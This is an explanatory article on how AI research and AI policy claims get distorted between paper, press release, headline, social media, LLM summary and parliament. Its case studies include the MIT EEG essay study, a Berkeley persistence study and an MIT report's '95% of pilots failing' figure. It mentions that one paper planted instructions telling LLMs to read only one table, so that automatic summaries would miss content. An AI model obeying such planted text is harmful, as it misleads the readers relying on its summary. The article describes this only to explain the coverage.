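# Misreporting of AI research and AI law, and its effects on public risk perception, policy and forecasts

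## What misreporting is and where it enters

Misreporting is publishing an account that would give an ordinary reader a false belief about what a source found, decided or said, whether or not anyone intended it. In artificial intelligence, the source may be a scientific paper, a company's test results, a court ruling, a bill or an interview. Most people learn about these sources from news stories, announcements, posts and summaries instead of reading them, and form their views from these accounts about how dangerous AI is, what the law should do about it and how fast it will advance. Scholars have measured misreporting most carefully in health news and in coverage of the US Supreme Court. Studies of AI coverage are newer, and many measure tone or sourcing rather than accuracy.

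The definition doesn't mention motive, so misreporting differs from disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false. Researchers on the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* project, which studies overstatement in academic writing, believe that bad intent explains only a minority of cases. They attribute most of the rest to the wish for a clear story and to academic incentives to sound confident.

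Honest disagreement over interpretation is not misreporting. Two writers may draw opposite lessons from a result, but if both describe it correctly, readers of either one will know what the researchers found. Accurately reporting a bad study is not misreporting either. Readers may well come away with a false belief about the world, but their belief about the study is true, and correcting the study is up to the researchers and their reviewers.

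Misreporting takes four main forms. Suppose a study found that 200 fourteen-year-olds in one city gained three points on a mathematics test after using a chatbot tutor for six weeks. Exaggeration is a claim in the same direction as the source's but stronger or broader than the source supports, such as "AI tutors transform children's education." An inverted finding is a report whose main message contradicts the source, such as "Chatbot tutors hold pupils back in maths." A dropped condition is a true result reported without the setting, population, model version or date that limits it, such as "Chatbot tutors raise maths scores by three points." Headline-only reading happens when a reader forms or passes on a belief without opening the article, as when a parent sees "Could AI replace maths teachers?" above a careful story and tells the school that a study has shown it can. Real cases often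 combine several of these forms.

### One study, link by link

A finding usually passes through many people before it reaches the public. A court ruling reaches the public in much the same way as a paper, but it starts with the judges' opinion, and the parties' statements take the place of a press release.

| Link | Who controls it | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or ruling | Researchers or judges | Little, though the text may itself overstate |
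| Abstract or official summary | The same researchers; court staff | Limitations, minor results |
| Press release, launch post or project page | Publicity staff, sometimes the researchers | Unwelcome results, fair comparisons |
| First news story | Reporter and editor | Method, size of the effect |
| Headline | Usually an editor | Hedges, who took part |
| Copied stories | Staff at other outlets | Contact with the paper, later corrections |
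| Social post | Whoever posts | Everything except one number or phrase |
| AI summary | The user and the model's developer | Hedging |
| Official's briefing or speech | Aides and officials | Date, status, the original wording |

One AI study went from publication to a debate in the British parliament in four weeks, passing through nearly all of these links. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 June 2025, described an experiment at the MIT Media Lab with 54 participants. For three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers got ChatGPT. Participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps throughout, which recorded small voltage changes at the scalp. The unaided writers showed the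 most connectivity, meaning statistical coupling between signals from different places on the head, and the ChatGPT users showed the least. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

The paper runs to 206 pages. The abstract gives the number of participants but no limitations, and in its second-to-last sentence the researchers write that "over four months" users of large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". The study did span four months, but for the main comparison each ChatGPT user wrote three essays of 20 minutes each.

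The project's web page, Kosmyna and Hauptmann's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), listed seven limitations, among them that all participants came from one area and that the findings "may not generalize across tasks". It also described the conclusions as preliminary because peer review had not finished. But Kosmyna went further than the paper in an early *Time* story, Chow's *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (2025), saying that "developing brains are at the highest risk", although the youngest participants were 18.

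Chow told readers that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that the sample was small. The headline left out both points and added "critical thinking", for which the abstract describes no test. Other headlines went further. The Hill's *ChatGPT use linked to cognitive decline* and The Independent's *ChatGPT use linked to cognitive decline, research reveals* used a phrase that most people associate with ageing and dementia. Decline means getting worse over time, but the study mainly compared different people using different tools. By 20 June the story had reached Pakistan, where The Express Tribune ran *Excessive AI use may lead to cognitive decline, reveals MIT study* (2025). *Time* did not publish its correction, about how the paper had described the version of ChatGPT, until 23 June.

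MIT News then repeated the stronger wording in a digest of press coverage, presenting The Hill's line that ChatGPT can "harm an individual's critical thinking over time" as something MIT researchers had found. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* listed The Hill and The Independent among the outlets that had featured the work. On their own page, Kosmyna and Hauptmann list coverage "that did not make sensationalist claims and headlines", which includes *Time* but neither The Hill nor The Independent.

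Social media probably reached more people than any of this did. The BS Detector's newsletter article *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* reports that one Twitter thread drew about 17 million impressions in a day, and rejects the idea that the study showed a 47% reduction in brain connectivity. Dataconomy (2025) reported that another account, with three million followers, announced "the first brain scan study". In Kosmyna and Hauptmann's *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), the researchers asked writers to avoid "brain scans", "dumb", "brain rot" and "terrifying findings". They also complained that many journalists and readers had used LLMs to summarise the paper. Kosmyna had expected this. Chow reported that the paper contained traps, such as an instruction to LLMs to read only a certain table, so that automatic summaries would miss most of the content. Even without traps,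 the Pennsylvania group found, LLM summaries of papers frequently removed hedges and strengthened causal claims.

On 8 July 2025 British MPs debated generative AI in schools (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 8th July 2025*, 2025). Zöe Franklin, a Liberal Democrat, said that "brain scans revealed a 32% drop in cognitive load" and that after "just weeks of use" 83% of the students could not remember what they had supposedly written. Neither number appears in the study's abstract or on its project page, which describes a test of quoting from an essay that the participant had finished minutes before. Franklin said twice that the study had not been peer reviewed. A few minutes later the Conservative Neil O'Brien referred back to her speech and described the study as using brain measurements "to show a decline in critical thinking", without mentioning the lack of peer review.

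Parliament's own specialists did better. In a later briefing on AI in education, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) cautioned that much of the recent research relies on small-scale interventions and self-reported outcomes.

Journalists are not to blame for all of this. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argued that the paper overinterprets its data. By their calculation, the design needed about 159 participants. Some comparisons between essay topics rested on two to four essays per group. Kosmyna and colleagues counted "significant connections", which show where one group's coupling exceeded another's, so a lower count does not establish that a group's brains were less active overall. Yet they wrote in the abstract that "cognitive activity scaled down" with tool use, which is close to Franklin's "dramatically lower brain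 activity". The paper also contradicts itself on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, so a journalist could have reported either version faithfully. As Chow noted, MIT had distanced itself from a doctoral student's paper on AI and productivity a month before the *Time* story, and accurate reporting of that paper would not have protected readers either.

Experts also disagree legitimately about what the same study means. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, reprinted from *Nature*, quoted Kosmyna's view that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, since it can be a sign of engagement or of overload. The neuroscientist Adam Green saw support for a worry that heavy use of AI leaves brains less practised in creative work, but noted that participants in the fourth session were rewriting essays on familiar topics, which might explain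 the result. The article explained both what the experiment had found and why experts interpret it differently.

### How researchers measure distortion

The standard way to measure exaggeration is coding. Researchers collect a set of sources and the stories about each one, and trained readers answer the same questions about both. They record whom the main claim concerns, whether the text advises people to do anything, and how strong the claim is, on a scale from "X goes with Y" through "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y". If the answer for the story is stronger than the answer for the source, they mark the story as exaggerated. Normally two people code some of the material independently, so that the researchers can report how often the two agree.

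The errors a coder finds depend largely on the questions the coder has to answer. The Hill's headline referred to "cognitive decline", which the experiment did not measure. A coder who looked only at causal verbs would miss this error, because the headline's "linked to" is a cautious phrase. The coder would need a question about outcomes to catch it.

Comparing a news story with the paper it covers shows whether the journalist changed the claim, but it doesn't detect an overstatement copied from the paper itself. The Pennsylvania group therefore checked papers' claims against their study designs. They examined 194,631 cross-sectional articles from the social sciences, which measure everything at one moment and so ordinarily cannot show what caused what. On average, 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the share rose from about 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. These figures are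 not specific to AI research, but they suggest that a paper's abstract is an unreliable standard of truth. In experiments by the same group, readers were more likely to believe that a finding was causal when the abstract used causal phrasing, and the effect weakened when the abstract clearly labelled the study design. Such experiments fit the definition of misreporting most closely, because they measure what readers end up believing.

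Studies of distortion often give their results as odds ratios. If 60 of 100 news stories based on exaggerated press releases exaggerate, and 20 of 100 based on careful releases do, the odds of exaggeration are 60 to 40 (1.5) in the first group and 20 to 80 (0.25) in the second. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6, where 1 would mean no difference. But exaggeration is only three times as likely in the first group, because the proportions are 60% and 20%. Reporters confuse these two ratios often enough that the odds ratio is itself a source of misreporting.

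A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the imaginary 200 stories, the interval runs from about 3.2 to 11.3. With 10 stories in each group and the same proportions, the odds ratio is still 6, but the interval runs from about 0.8 to 44. This interval includes 1, so the smaller study could not rule out that press releases make no difference.

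Most large studies of AI news have measured its topics, sources and tone rather than its accuracy. Nielsen reviewed several of them in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The institute's 2018 research found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. A review of 30 studies found that most reported largely positive evaluations of the technology. These findings are good evidence about who sets the agenda, but they cannot show how often the stories were wrong, because nobody compared the stories with their sources. An enthusiastic article may report a company's test result accurately, with its conditions, while a gloomy one misstates a study,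 as some coverage of the MIT experiment did. Classifying articles by tone would label that coverage critical but miss the error.

### A disputed case: Axios and Amodei

Coding is simplest when the source is a document. When the source is a person, or several unnamed people, there may be nothing to compare the story with. On 25 November 2026 the US news site Axios published "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". Shared links to the story carried a different title, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026). Mills reported, from unnamed sources, that executives at other companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mills added that critics saw this as a slippery slope to giving up free will.

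Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He argued that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He wrote that handing over governance would be "a terrible idea" (post quoted at length in Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He described his view of AI doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug as "mixed".

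Axios stood by the story. Mills had quoted Amodei directly, including from a February interview with the *New York Times* in which he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She had also included his remark that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, and Anthropic's reply that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The same day, Mills (2026) described Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

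The headline fails the test because someone who read nothing else would believe that at least one AI leader favours giving up human free will, and the article quotes nobody who does. Critics use the phrase to predict where the other view would lead. Readers can tell from the article alone, without relying on Amodei's account, that the headline exaggerates the story.

The body of the article is harder to judge, partly because Amodei can deny wanting government by AI and still want AI to make some life-critical decisions. The full February interview would help to settle whether Mills represented him fairly. If Amodei was talking about things like driving and medical diagnosis, the article misled readers who took it to mean that he wants AI to run society. If he meant public decisions, the article was fair and his post played down his earlier remarks.

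The article's claims about Anthropic's staff vary in strength. Its opening sentence calls the view "common", but further down it says a consensus has developed "among some employees". It also combines a forecast with a recommendation when it describes the consensus as being that humanity "will — and in many cases should" hand over authority. Many people expect this without wanting it. Settling the matter would take internal messages, named witnesses or a staff survey showing how many employees Mills's sources were describing and which of the two claims those employees accept. Neither Anthropic's statement about how it trains Claude nor Axios's assurance that the report "speaks for itself" provides that information.

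## Exaggeration between the paper and the headline

Unlike the Axios story, news about a scientific paper can be checked against a published source. Researchers who study health news have compared hundreds of papers at a time with their coverage to find the step at which claims become exaggerated. AI findings pass through the same steps, but most counts of exaggeration come from medicine and psychology.

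### University press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 stories from the national press. Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours. A second person repeated about a quarter of the coding, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

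The coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper. They graded advice from none to a direct instruction to the reader. They graded the strength of causal claims on a seven-point scale, but only for observational studies of people. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they noted whether the text presented the result as a finding about people.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study at the same universities with 348 releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded everything.

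| Kind of claim | Releases from | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | Stories that exaggerated after a careful release | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| Cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Cause | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 (9.0 to 62) |
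| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 (6.1 to 116) |

The odds ratio of 56 for animal research compares 86% of stories with 10%, which is about nine times the share, not 56 times.

Sumner and colleagues concluded that most of the exaggeration was already in the press release. Multiplying the 2011 rates by the number of stories in each group supports this. About three quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed a release with the same fault, as did about seven in ten of those with exaggerated causal claims and more than eight in ten of those that exaggerated animal research. Reporters also added some exaggeration. Nearly one in five stories that followed a careful release claimed a cause that the researchers had not claimed.

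This doesn't prove that the releases misled the journalists. A vivid paper could have led both the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate, and some reporters may have worked from a separate release from the journal.

The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration was the cause. For example, if a paper connected chocolate with a lower risk of disease and the press officer added a sensible warning against eating too much, the coder had to mark the warning as exaggeration because the paper contained no such advice. The causal scale has a similar but milder problem. Adams and colleagues had found earlier that readers do not consistently distinguish "linked to" from "might increase", so some of the steps that coders counted would not have misled anyone. In a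 reanalysis of the 2011 material without those steps, fewer texts counted as exaggerated, but exaggerated releases were still associated with exaggerated stories. Buhse and colleagues (2018) studied medical news in German and found that 45% of headlines made stronger causal statements than the papers.

Only the animal figure fell clearly between the two samples, from 36% to 21% of releases. Some researchers and press officers had told the Cardiff group that they left animals out to avoid identifying the laboratories. In 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to mention animal research in their press material. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement explains the fall, but with only two samples they cannot separate its effect from other changes in those years.

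Sumner and colleagues found no reliable sign that exaggerated press releases get more coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one story, against 50% of careful ones, and the interval for the difference ran from 9 points lower to 22 points higher. Bratton and colleagues found no significant difference either. But the exaggerated releases did better in all six comparisons across the two studies, by between 1 and 12 points, and samples of this size could easily miss a real advantage that small. Schat and colleagues (2018) found that, among 129 Dutch university releases, exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get into the news. Exaggeration may therefore bring modestly more coverage. Caution doesn't seem to reduce coverage, since the few 2011 releases with a caveat about a causal claim were covered 69% of the time, against 51% for the rest. Adams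 and colleagues later tested the wording of releases in a randomised trial.

### Overstatement in the paper itself

Sumner and colleagues took the paper as their baseline, but Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) also checked the paper itself in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*. They looked for "spin", meaning reporting that plays up the benefit of the treatment, in 70 press releases about randomised trials from EurekAlert!, an online database of science releases. In a typical case, a trial fails to show a difference between two treatments and the researchers conclude that the two work equally well.

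The study found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. Releases had spin for 93% of the abstracts that had it and 17% of those that didn't. Spin seemed more common in releases for small trials and for trials in specialist journals, but in the full analysis only spin in the abstract predicted spin in the release. The study also found news coverage of 41 of the trials. Seventeen of those trials had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of them the same spin appeared in the release and then in the news. Press offices added spin to the releases for three of the other 24.

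Yavchitz and colleagues also had pairs of assessors judge whether patients should get a treatment, some from the full paper and others from the press release or news item alone. Assessors judged 54% of the treatments beneficial from the papers and 79% from the press releases. Those who read the news items overrated the treatment in 10 of 41 cases. Although the assessors were trained, two people looking for spin in the same text agreed only moderately.

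The Pennsylvania study of causal language covers far more papers. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and three colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, and Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reprints the abstract. They found causal language in the title or abstract of 46% of cross-sectional articles. That figure depends on how they collected and labelled the papers, which the news site Silicon Canals described in detail. The team searched five databases for keywords associated with cross-sectional methods and excluded studies whose designs can support a causal claim. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled a set of abstracts, and the team checked its labels against those of expert coders. They then trained a smaller language model on those labels and used it to classify all 194,631 articles.

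The labels rarely marked a claim as causal when the experts disagreed, but they missed some causal claims that the experts caught, which probably makes the 46.3% figure a little low. Another error pushes the figure up: when two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals by hand, they found that only 68% of the papers were strictly cross-sectional, and some of the rest may have justified their stronger language.

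A journal's high ranking gives reporters little protection against exaggeration. Among the articles that the team could match to a journal ranking, 54.4% of abstracts in the higher-ranked half used causal language, against 43.3% in the lower half. By 2024 the rate of causal language was 84% in business research, 67% in economics and 55% in psychology. Reading past the abstract helps somewhat. Isch and colleagues matched individual claims in the full text of 100 articles to the claims in their abstracts, and only 26.8% were causal claims that the design could not support. But all 25 papers in that sample with a flat causal claim in the title or abstract repeated it in the body. Eleven of the 25 papers with purely descriptive abstracts also made a causal claim in the body.

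### What readers and language models make of an abstract

Isch and colleagues then gave real abstracts to 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. One group read the original, with its causal phrasing. A second read a rewrite with the same content in associational language, which describes two things as going together without implying that one causes the other. A third got the original plus a short methodological note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causes by itself. A fourth got the note and feedback, presented as coming from an AI, that pointed out the problem of interpretation. The fifth gave its opinions before and after reading, to show how much reading an abstract changes them.

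When asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, people agreed less if they had seen the label (β = −0.4, 95% interval −0.56 to −0.19) or the rewrite (β = −0.3, −0.43 to −0.07). The coefficient β measures how far each change moved the ratings, and the researchers call these effects medium-sized. The average answer in every group was still on the "agree" side of the scale. When the researchers instead asked whether changing one thing would change the other, no version made a significant difference.

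Participants also summarised the study in their own words, and the team gave the same material to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

| What the reader or model received | People's summaries that made a causal claim | GPT-4.1's summaries that made a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with the methodological label | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with the label and "AI" feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
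| Associational rewrite | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The label alone did not reduce people's causal summaries by a statistically significant amount, whereas the rewrite did. GPT-4.1 responded in the opposite way. A warning cut its causal claims by more than half, but when the abstract contained no causal claim at all, the model supplied one about nine times in ten. Half the human readers did so too. Isch and colleagues warn against ranking people and machines on these figures, because the two experiments answer different questions. For news, the human column is the more awkward one. A journalist is also a reader, and if half of a group of graduates turn "goes with" into "causes" when they paraphrase, some reporters will do it from a flawless press release. (The participants were members of an online research panel, so how reporters would score is a guess.)

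A follow-up tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, each of which summarised 100 articles under four instructions. When asked for plain language at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, or for the real-world significance of the work, as a busy reader might ask, all five models made unqualified causal claims more often than the abstracts did. An instruction to be cautious lowered the average to 5.0%, though GPT-4.1 did not improve. Giving the models the full paper instead of the abstract made no detectable difference.

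The researchers' own university publicised these findings without exaggerating them. The headline of the Annenberg School for Communication's 7 October 2026 release, *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, includes both halves of the result.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Two days later, the University of California, Berkeley published a release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The science journalist Elise Cutts, who was at first delighted by the headline, noted that the release also used the phrase "landmark study" (*Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, 2026).

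*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans recruited online, a larger sample than in most studies in its field. The researchers recruited that many partly because earlier work, including the MIT essay experiment, had relied on small samples. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and all participants attempted the same three problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers, pay did not depend on the score, and participants could skip any problem. The study used the share of problems solved to measure performance and the share skipped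 to measure persistence.

The second experiment added a test before the practice round. It gave the comparison group a sidebar too, with worked solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost a sidebar at the end. The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The sessions took about 13 to 15 minutes.

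| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment produced the widest gap in solved problems, but it had a flaw that the researchers acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The analysis left out 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 without AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. When Liu and colleagues screened everyone with an unaided test, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

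The evidence on persistence, the subject of Berkeley's headline, was weaker. In the improved fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was 3 percentage points and not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.24, so a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four if AI had no effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harm falls on people who asked for answers outright. They made up 61% of the AI group and skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% among those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the researchers acknowledge that this comparison may not show cause. In the reading experiment the difference in skipping was significant, 8% against 1%, but there the team also counted any answer within five seconds as a skip. The result that held in all three experiments was that people solved fewer problems after losing the assistant,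 which the headline doesn't mention.

Readers of that headline would also take "erodes your ability" to mean lasting damage. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and list as a limitation that they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Berkeley's press office therefore misreported the study in two ways, by omitting the conditions of the experiment and by exaggerating the remaining claim. A coder using the Cardiff causal scale would not have flagged the headline, because the experiments were randomised and the paper's own title makes an equally unqualified causal claim.

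They also supplied much of the rest of the wording. In the paper's introduction, they write that AI assistance "erodes precisely these capacities", meaning persistence and the ability to regulate effort, but two sentences later they urge caution about applying the results to all tasks. The press office kept the verb but left out the caution. An article on the website of Carnegie Mellon University, Liu's own institution, had gone further in May. Cramer (2026), *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, described AI as possibly dangerous "even in the short term", although the experimenters measured only answers to test questions, not brain activity.

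On 11 October the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the Berkeley release on the social network Bluesky. He compared the experiment to asking people to dig holes, giving one group shovels and the other trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. Someone who has just lost a shovel may dig badly for a few minutes because they are annoyed or haven't practised with a trowel, without having become a worse digger. The sidebars that Liu and colleagues gave the comparison groups in the later experiments only partly answer this objection. Those groups lost some old worked solutions (in the fractions test) or some general test-taking tips (in the reading test), which is a smaller loss than a machine that answers everything. The researchers propose a similar mechanism among others, that people get used to tasks taking seconds and unaided work then feels harder.

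Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, replied that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" and that this was not the author's fault. Bergstrom disagreed "vehemently": "It is ABSOLUTELY the author's fault if a university press office misrepresents their work". He argued that newspapers may not let scientists check a story, but university press offices do, and scientists have a duty to check. Cutts largely agreed with him about press releases, which she called ads that institutions write to catch the media's attention, but said scientists have no such control over news outlets.

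The older evidence favours Bergstrom on the general point. Sumner and colleagues reported that scientists help to draft most British university releases and approve them before they go out, so they placed most of the responsibility on the scientists. In the trial reports that Yavchitz and colleagues examined, press officers' releases had spin about as often as other people's (48% against 47%). It is less clear whether Dubey personally failed to check the release. The paper has five authors at five universities. Dubey works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the author with a Berkeley address is Brian Christian, so Dubey may never have seen a draft. Dubey also complained about "the press", while Bergstrom answered about the press office, so they could both be right.

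Dubey's earlier interviews weaken the defence a little. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* quotes Dubey warning of a "generation of learners and people who will not know what they're capable of". A fifteen-minute experiment can't support that as a finding. The paper's similar warnings are conditional on the effects accumulating over months or years, in which case they may prove hard to reverse. A journalist who quoted Dubey word for word would have left readers more alarmed than the data justify.

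The exchange did not change the coverage much. On 26 October, two weeks after Dubey's complaint, Live Science ran an article headlined *10 minutes is all it takes* for AI assistance "to erode your motivation". The sentence under the headline is accurate and limits the claim to people who used AI to get answers and then lost access to it.

### When journalists soften the claim

Despite these cases, large automated comparisons have found that news is not reliably bolder than science. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) found that journalists describe findings with less certainty than scientists do in their abstracts. Journalists tend to be vaguer about numbers, how likely a result is and how far it extends. But they also tend to drop scientists' own expressions of doubt, perhaps to make the work seem more objective.

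Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, paired 1.1 million statements in news stories with the matching statements in papers, and found the same softening of claims from abstracts. But journalists tended to overstate findings from the limitations sections. The Live Science story is a small example of how this can happen. Liu and colleagues leave open, among their limitations, whether the effects of AI use build up over time. The story's photo caption turns this open question into a warning that relying on AI "could harm long-term learning and critical thinking abilities", though the word "could" keeps the claim within bounds.

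These results conflict with the Cardiff figures less than they seem to. Sumner and colleagues coded the causal claims in a story's headline and first two sentences, while Wright and colleagues drew sentences from the whole article. A story can open with an unqualified claim and hedge it later, and the two methods would then score it differently. The Cardiff causal figures also cover only observational health research, where a correlation gives the least support for a causal claim. And if close to half of the abstracts in some fields overstate their case, a journalist who softens an abstract's claim may be correcting it rather than distorting it.

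Wright and colleagues found that press releases and specialist science and technology outlets reported papers' findings more faithfully than general news did. On Twitter, organisations' accounts were more faithful than individuals', and accounts with many followers changed the findings more than those with few.

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) includes the closest measurement for AI news, in its computer science results. People with a degree in the relevant subject compared findings in papers with the same findings in news stories and tweets. Across four disciplines, 42.5% of news findings and 67.4% of tweets were more general than the paper. Computer science findings became more certain in 43.5% of cases, compared with 29% to 32% in medicine, psychology and biology, and were stated with stronger causal claims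 in 18.5%, compared with 11% to 14%. But they were the least likely to become more general (42.9%, compared with 50% to 59%) or more sensational.

If AI news follows the same pattern, its typical fault would be false confidence more than sweeping generalisation. The figures are shaky, however, because the sample had only 168 computer science pairs, drawn from the whole discipline and not from AI alone, and the annotators agreed poorly. They agreed least on the certainty of computer science findings, where they did only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Annotators who disagree that much about a single sentence will often label two faithful versions of the same finding differently, and the researchers then count a distortion that never happened. That may be why Wührl and colleagues' two analyses differed so much. Human annotators found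 a changed causal relation in more than half of the pairs, but when the researchers ran a trained model over 35,150 pairs of paper and news findings, it classified the vast majority of the news findings as keeping the original causal relation.

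## Findings reported with the wrong number or the wrong direction

The annotators in the study of fine-grained distortions mostly looked for claims that were more certain, broader or more sensational than the source. Other errors replace the finding with a different one. A writer can use the wrong denominator, applying a percentage of one group to another. If 20 of a school's 100 pupils sit an exam and 5 pass, then 5% of the pupils passed and 25% of the candidates did, so a reporter who writes that 95% of candidates failed has mixed up the two groups. A writer can also report a part as the whole, for example by giving the price of a bakery's flour as the cost of running the bakery. A third error is to reverse the finding, as broadcasters did in 2012 when they announced that the US Supreme Court had struck down the health care law it had upheld. Two AI stories from 2025 contain all three errors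 between them. They show how such errors arise and spread, but not how common they are.

### "95% of generative AI pilots are failing"

NANDA is an MIT Media Lab project that develops protocols to let AI agents find and work with one another. In July 2025 four people connected with it wrote a report on how businesses use generative AI. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews at 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. On 18 August Sheryl Estrada (2025) covered the report in *Fortune* under the headline *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*.

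The number comes from a bar chart about task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for one job such as reviewing contracts. Of the organisations, 60% had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted them and 5% had "successfully implemented" them. The chart doesn't label the group behind these percentages, but they must be shares of all the organisations. If each bar were a share of the bar before, only 0.6% of organisations (5% of 20% of 60%) would have succeeded, which is a third of one company out of 52. So 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot and could not have had one fail. Of the 20% that did run one, one in four succeeded.

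Challapally and colleagues reported that about 83% of pilots of general-purpose chatbots led to implementation. That is close to the 80% obtained by dividing the share of organisations that had implemented a chatbot (40%) by the share that had piloted one (50%). For task-specific tools, they instead wrote of a "95% failure rate", and elsewhere they applied the corresponding 5% to several different groups.

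| Wording in the report | Group described | Fit with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| "just 5 percent reached production" | Organisations | Fits |
| "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value" | Pilots | Wrong group, and the chart has no information about millions |
| "only 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production" | Tools | Wrong group; the chart counts organisations |
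| "95% of organizations are getting zero return" | Organisations | Right group, wrong outcome |

Estrada's headline repeats a mistake from the report's executive summary, much as press releases about medical trials repeated the spin in the trials' abstracts.

Even the corrected rate is very uncertain. The report gives only rounded percentages, and Challapally and colleagues note that sample sizes vary by category, so any count of companies is an inference. If the chart rests on the 52 interviews, about 3 companies succeeded and about 10 ran pilots. The 95% interval for the success rate is then roughly 2% to 16% among all 52, and roughly 11% to 60% among the 10 that ran pilots. With only 10 pilots, a different answer from one company would have moved the rate from 30% to 20% or 40%. The intervals also assume a random sample, but these companies had agreed to talk about their AI projects.

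The interviewers asked executives how many pilots their company had launched since January 2024, how many of those it now used at scale, and whether it had seen a measurable return from any of them. The answers would have given a real failure rate for pilots and a direct test of "zero return", but Challapally and colleagues published neither.

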